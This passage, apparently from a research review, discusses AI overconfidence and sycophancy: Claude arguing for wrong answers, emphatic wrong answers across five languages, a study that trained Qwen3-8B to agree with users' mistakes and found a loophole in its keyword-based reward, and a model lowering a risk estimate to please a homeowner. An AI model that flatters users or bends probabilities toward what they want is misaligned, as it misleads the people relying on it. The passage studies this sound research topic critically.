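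After Claude had argued for a wrong answer and a quiz taker had remained at least 80% sure of the right one, that person followed Claude's advice less often (61% of the time, down from 73%). There was no such drop for human persuaders. A rater who judges one reply at a time has little chance to become wary, so these raters may reward confident mistakes more than long-term users would.

### Confident answers in several languages

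The danger of a confident answer depends on how often it is wrong and how readily people believe it. Rathi and colleagues measured the two separately. They asked three models multiple-choice questions in five languages and counted how often answers with emphatic wording, such as "I am 100% sure", were wrong. In English, 11% of GPT-4o's emphatic answers were wrong, compared with 38% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Both models' emphatic answers were wrong more often in every other language than in English.

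Bilingual participants then saw difficult geography questions with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and said whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on emphatic openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They relied even more on plain statements with no expression of certainty, so a model can get people to rely on its answers more just by leaving out expressions of doubt.

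Multiplying the two rates gives a rough chance that someone will rely on an emphatic answer that is wrong. This chance was 7% in English and 12% in Japanese for GPT-4o, and 25% and 55% for Llama 3.1 8B. The calculation assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, and the two rates come from different questions.

Whether people rely too much on confident models depends on the model, although Rathi and colleagues conclude that they do so in every language. GPT-4o's emphatic English answers were right 89% of the time, so people who relied on 66% of them were, if anything, too cautious on average. Llama's emphatic Japanese answers were right only 30% of the time, so relying on 79% of them would be a serious mistake.

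### Training a model to agree with mistakes

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to be sycophantic in order to test whether rewarding agreement damages calibration. In each of 3,000 training prompts, a user suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question and invited the model to agree. The model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for disagreeing and earned 0.2 for a neutral reply. It could earn up to half a point more for words such as "definitely".

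Sahoo then gave the model 1,000 exam questions from MMLU and estimated its internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to options A to D. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.097 in the original model and 0.103 after the sycophantic training. If the training had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 38% of the time. Accuracy fell slightly, from 55.6% to 54.9%.

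Sahoo estimates that the test could reliably detect only a rise of about 0.02 or more, over three times the rise measured. The result is therefore not evidence of a collapse, despite the paper's title, but it doesn't show that sycophantic training is harmless either. It does make a very large effect unlikely for this model, with this amount of training and on this kind of question.

The training may also have been too weak to make the model sycophantic. Before training, the model corrected the user in two of three sample replies, so the training had to reverse a tendency to disagree. The reward didn't always discourage disagreement, because it detected it by looking for particular words. In one sample, the user suggested "Keanu Reaves" as the painter of two famous works. The model replied that Keanu Reeves was an actor, that there seemed to be a mistake and that the answer should be someone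 like Edgar Degas. The quoted part of this reply contains none of the listed words, so by the published rule it would have earned 0.2 points as a neutral reply instead of losing 1. If the same reply had copied the user's misspelling, it would have earned a full point for agreeing.

The test might also have missed damage caused by the training. The exam questions contained no user opinion, so a model could have become much more agreeable without changing its answers. Training rewarded words of certainty, but Sahoo measured the probabilities of the answer options, which might have stayed the same even if the model said "definitely" more often. A better test would first check that the model had become more agreeable, then measure both its stated and internal confidence, with and without a user's opinion in the prompt.

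Sahoo also sees signs of lasting damage in the calibration error that remained after a statistical correction of the probabilities. This error was 0.042 for the sycophantic model and 0.037 for a version trained on correct trivia answers. But it was highest, at 0.060, for the original model, which had received neither kind of training.

### Adapting the explanation without changing the probability

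A model can adapt to its audience without being sycophantic, because readers differ in what they can understand. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) presents a system that estimates a user's expertise from the wording of a question and the rhythm of their typing, then adjusts the detail and terminology of the reply. In a study with 40 students and 1,270 questions, replies suited to the user's level raised average satisfaction from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5. The students reported their own expertise for this comparison, so the gain shows the benefit of matching replies to expertise, not of estimating expertise from typing.

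A model can adapt its explanation to the reader without changing the probability it reports. Suppose it estimates a 30% chance that a crack in a wall comes from the ground sinking under the house. It could tell the homeowner that there is about a 3 in 10 chance that sinking ground caused the crack, and explain what an inspector would look for. It could tell a structural engineer that the probability of subsidence being the cause is about 30%, and discuss the crack's width and angle.

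Now suppose the homeowner mentions that a buyer is coming tomorrow and that the crack is surely just old plaster. If the model replies that it is almost certainly cosmetic, it has changed the probability to suit the listener, although nothing about the wall has changed. Both kinds of adaptation might please the homeowner, so a satisfaction rating can't distinguish them. Park and colleagues measured satisfaction but not how likely readers thought the problem was after reading the replies. A simple check would be to ask them.

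The same probability may need different words in different languages. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, bilingual people relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese, where hedging is more common, than in English. They also relied more on emphatic replies in Japanese, so some of the difference may reflect a general willingness to rely on the model in Japanese. But if Japanese readers discount hedges, a literal translation of "I think" will sound surer to them than the original does to an English reader. The model would then have to hedge more strongly in Japanese, or give a number, to leave both readers equally sure.
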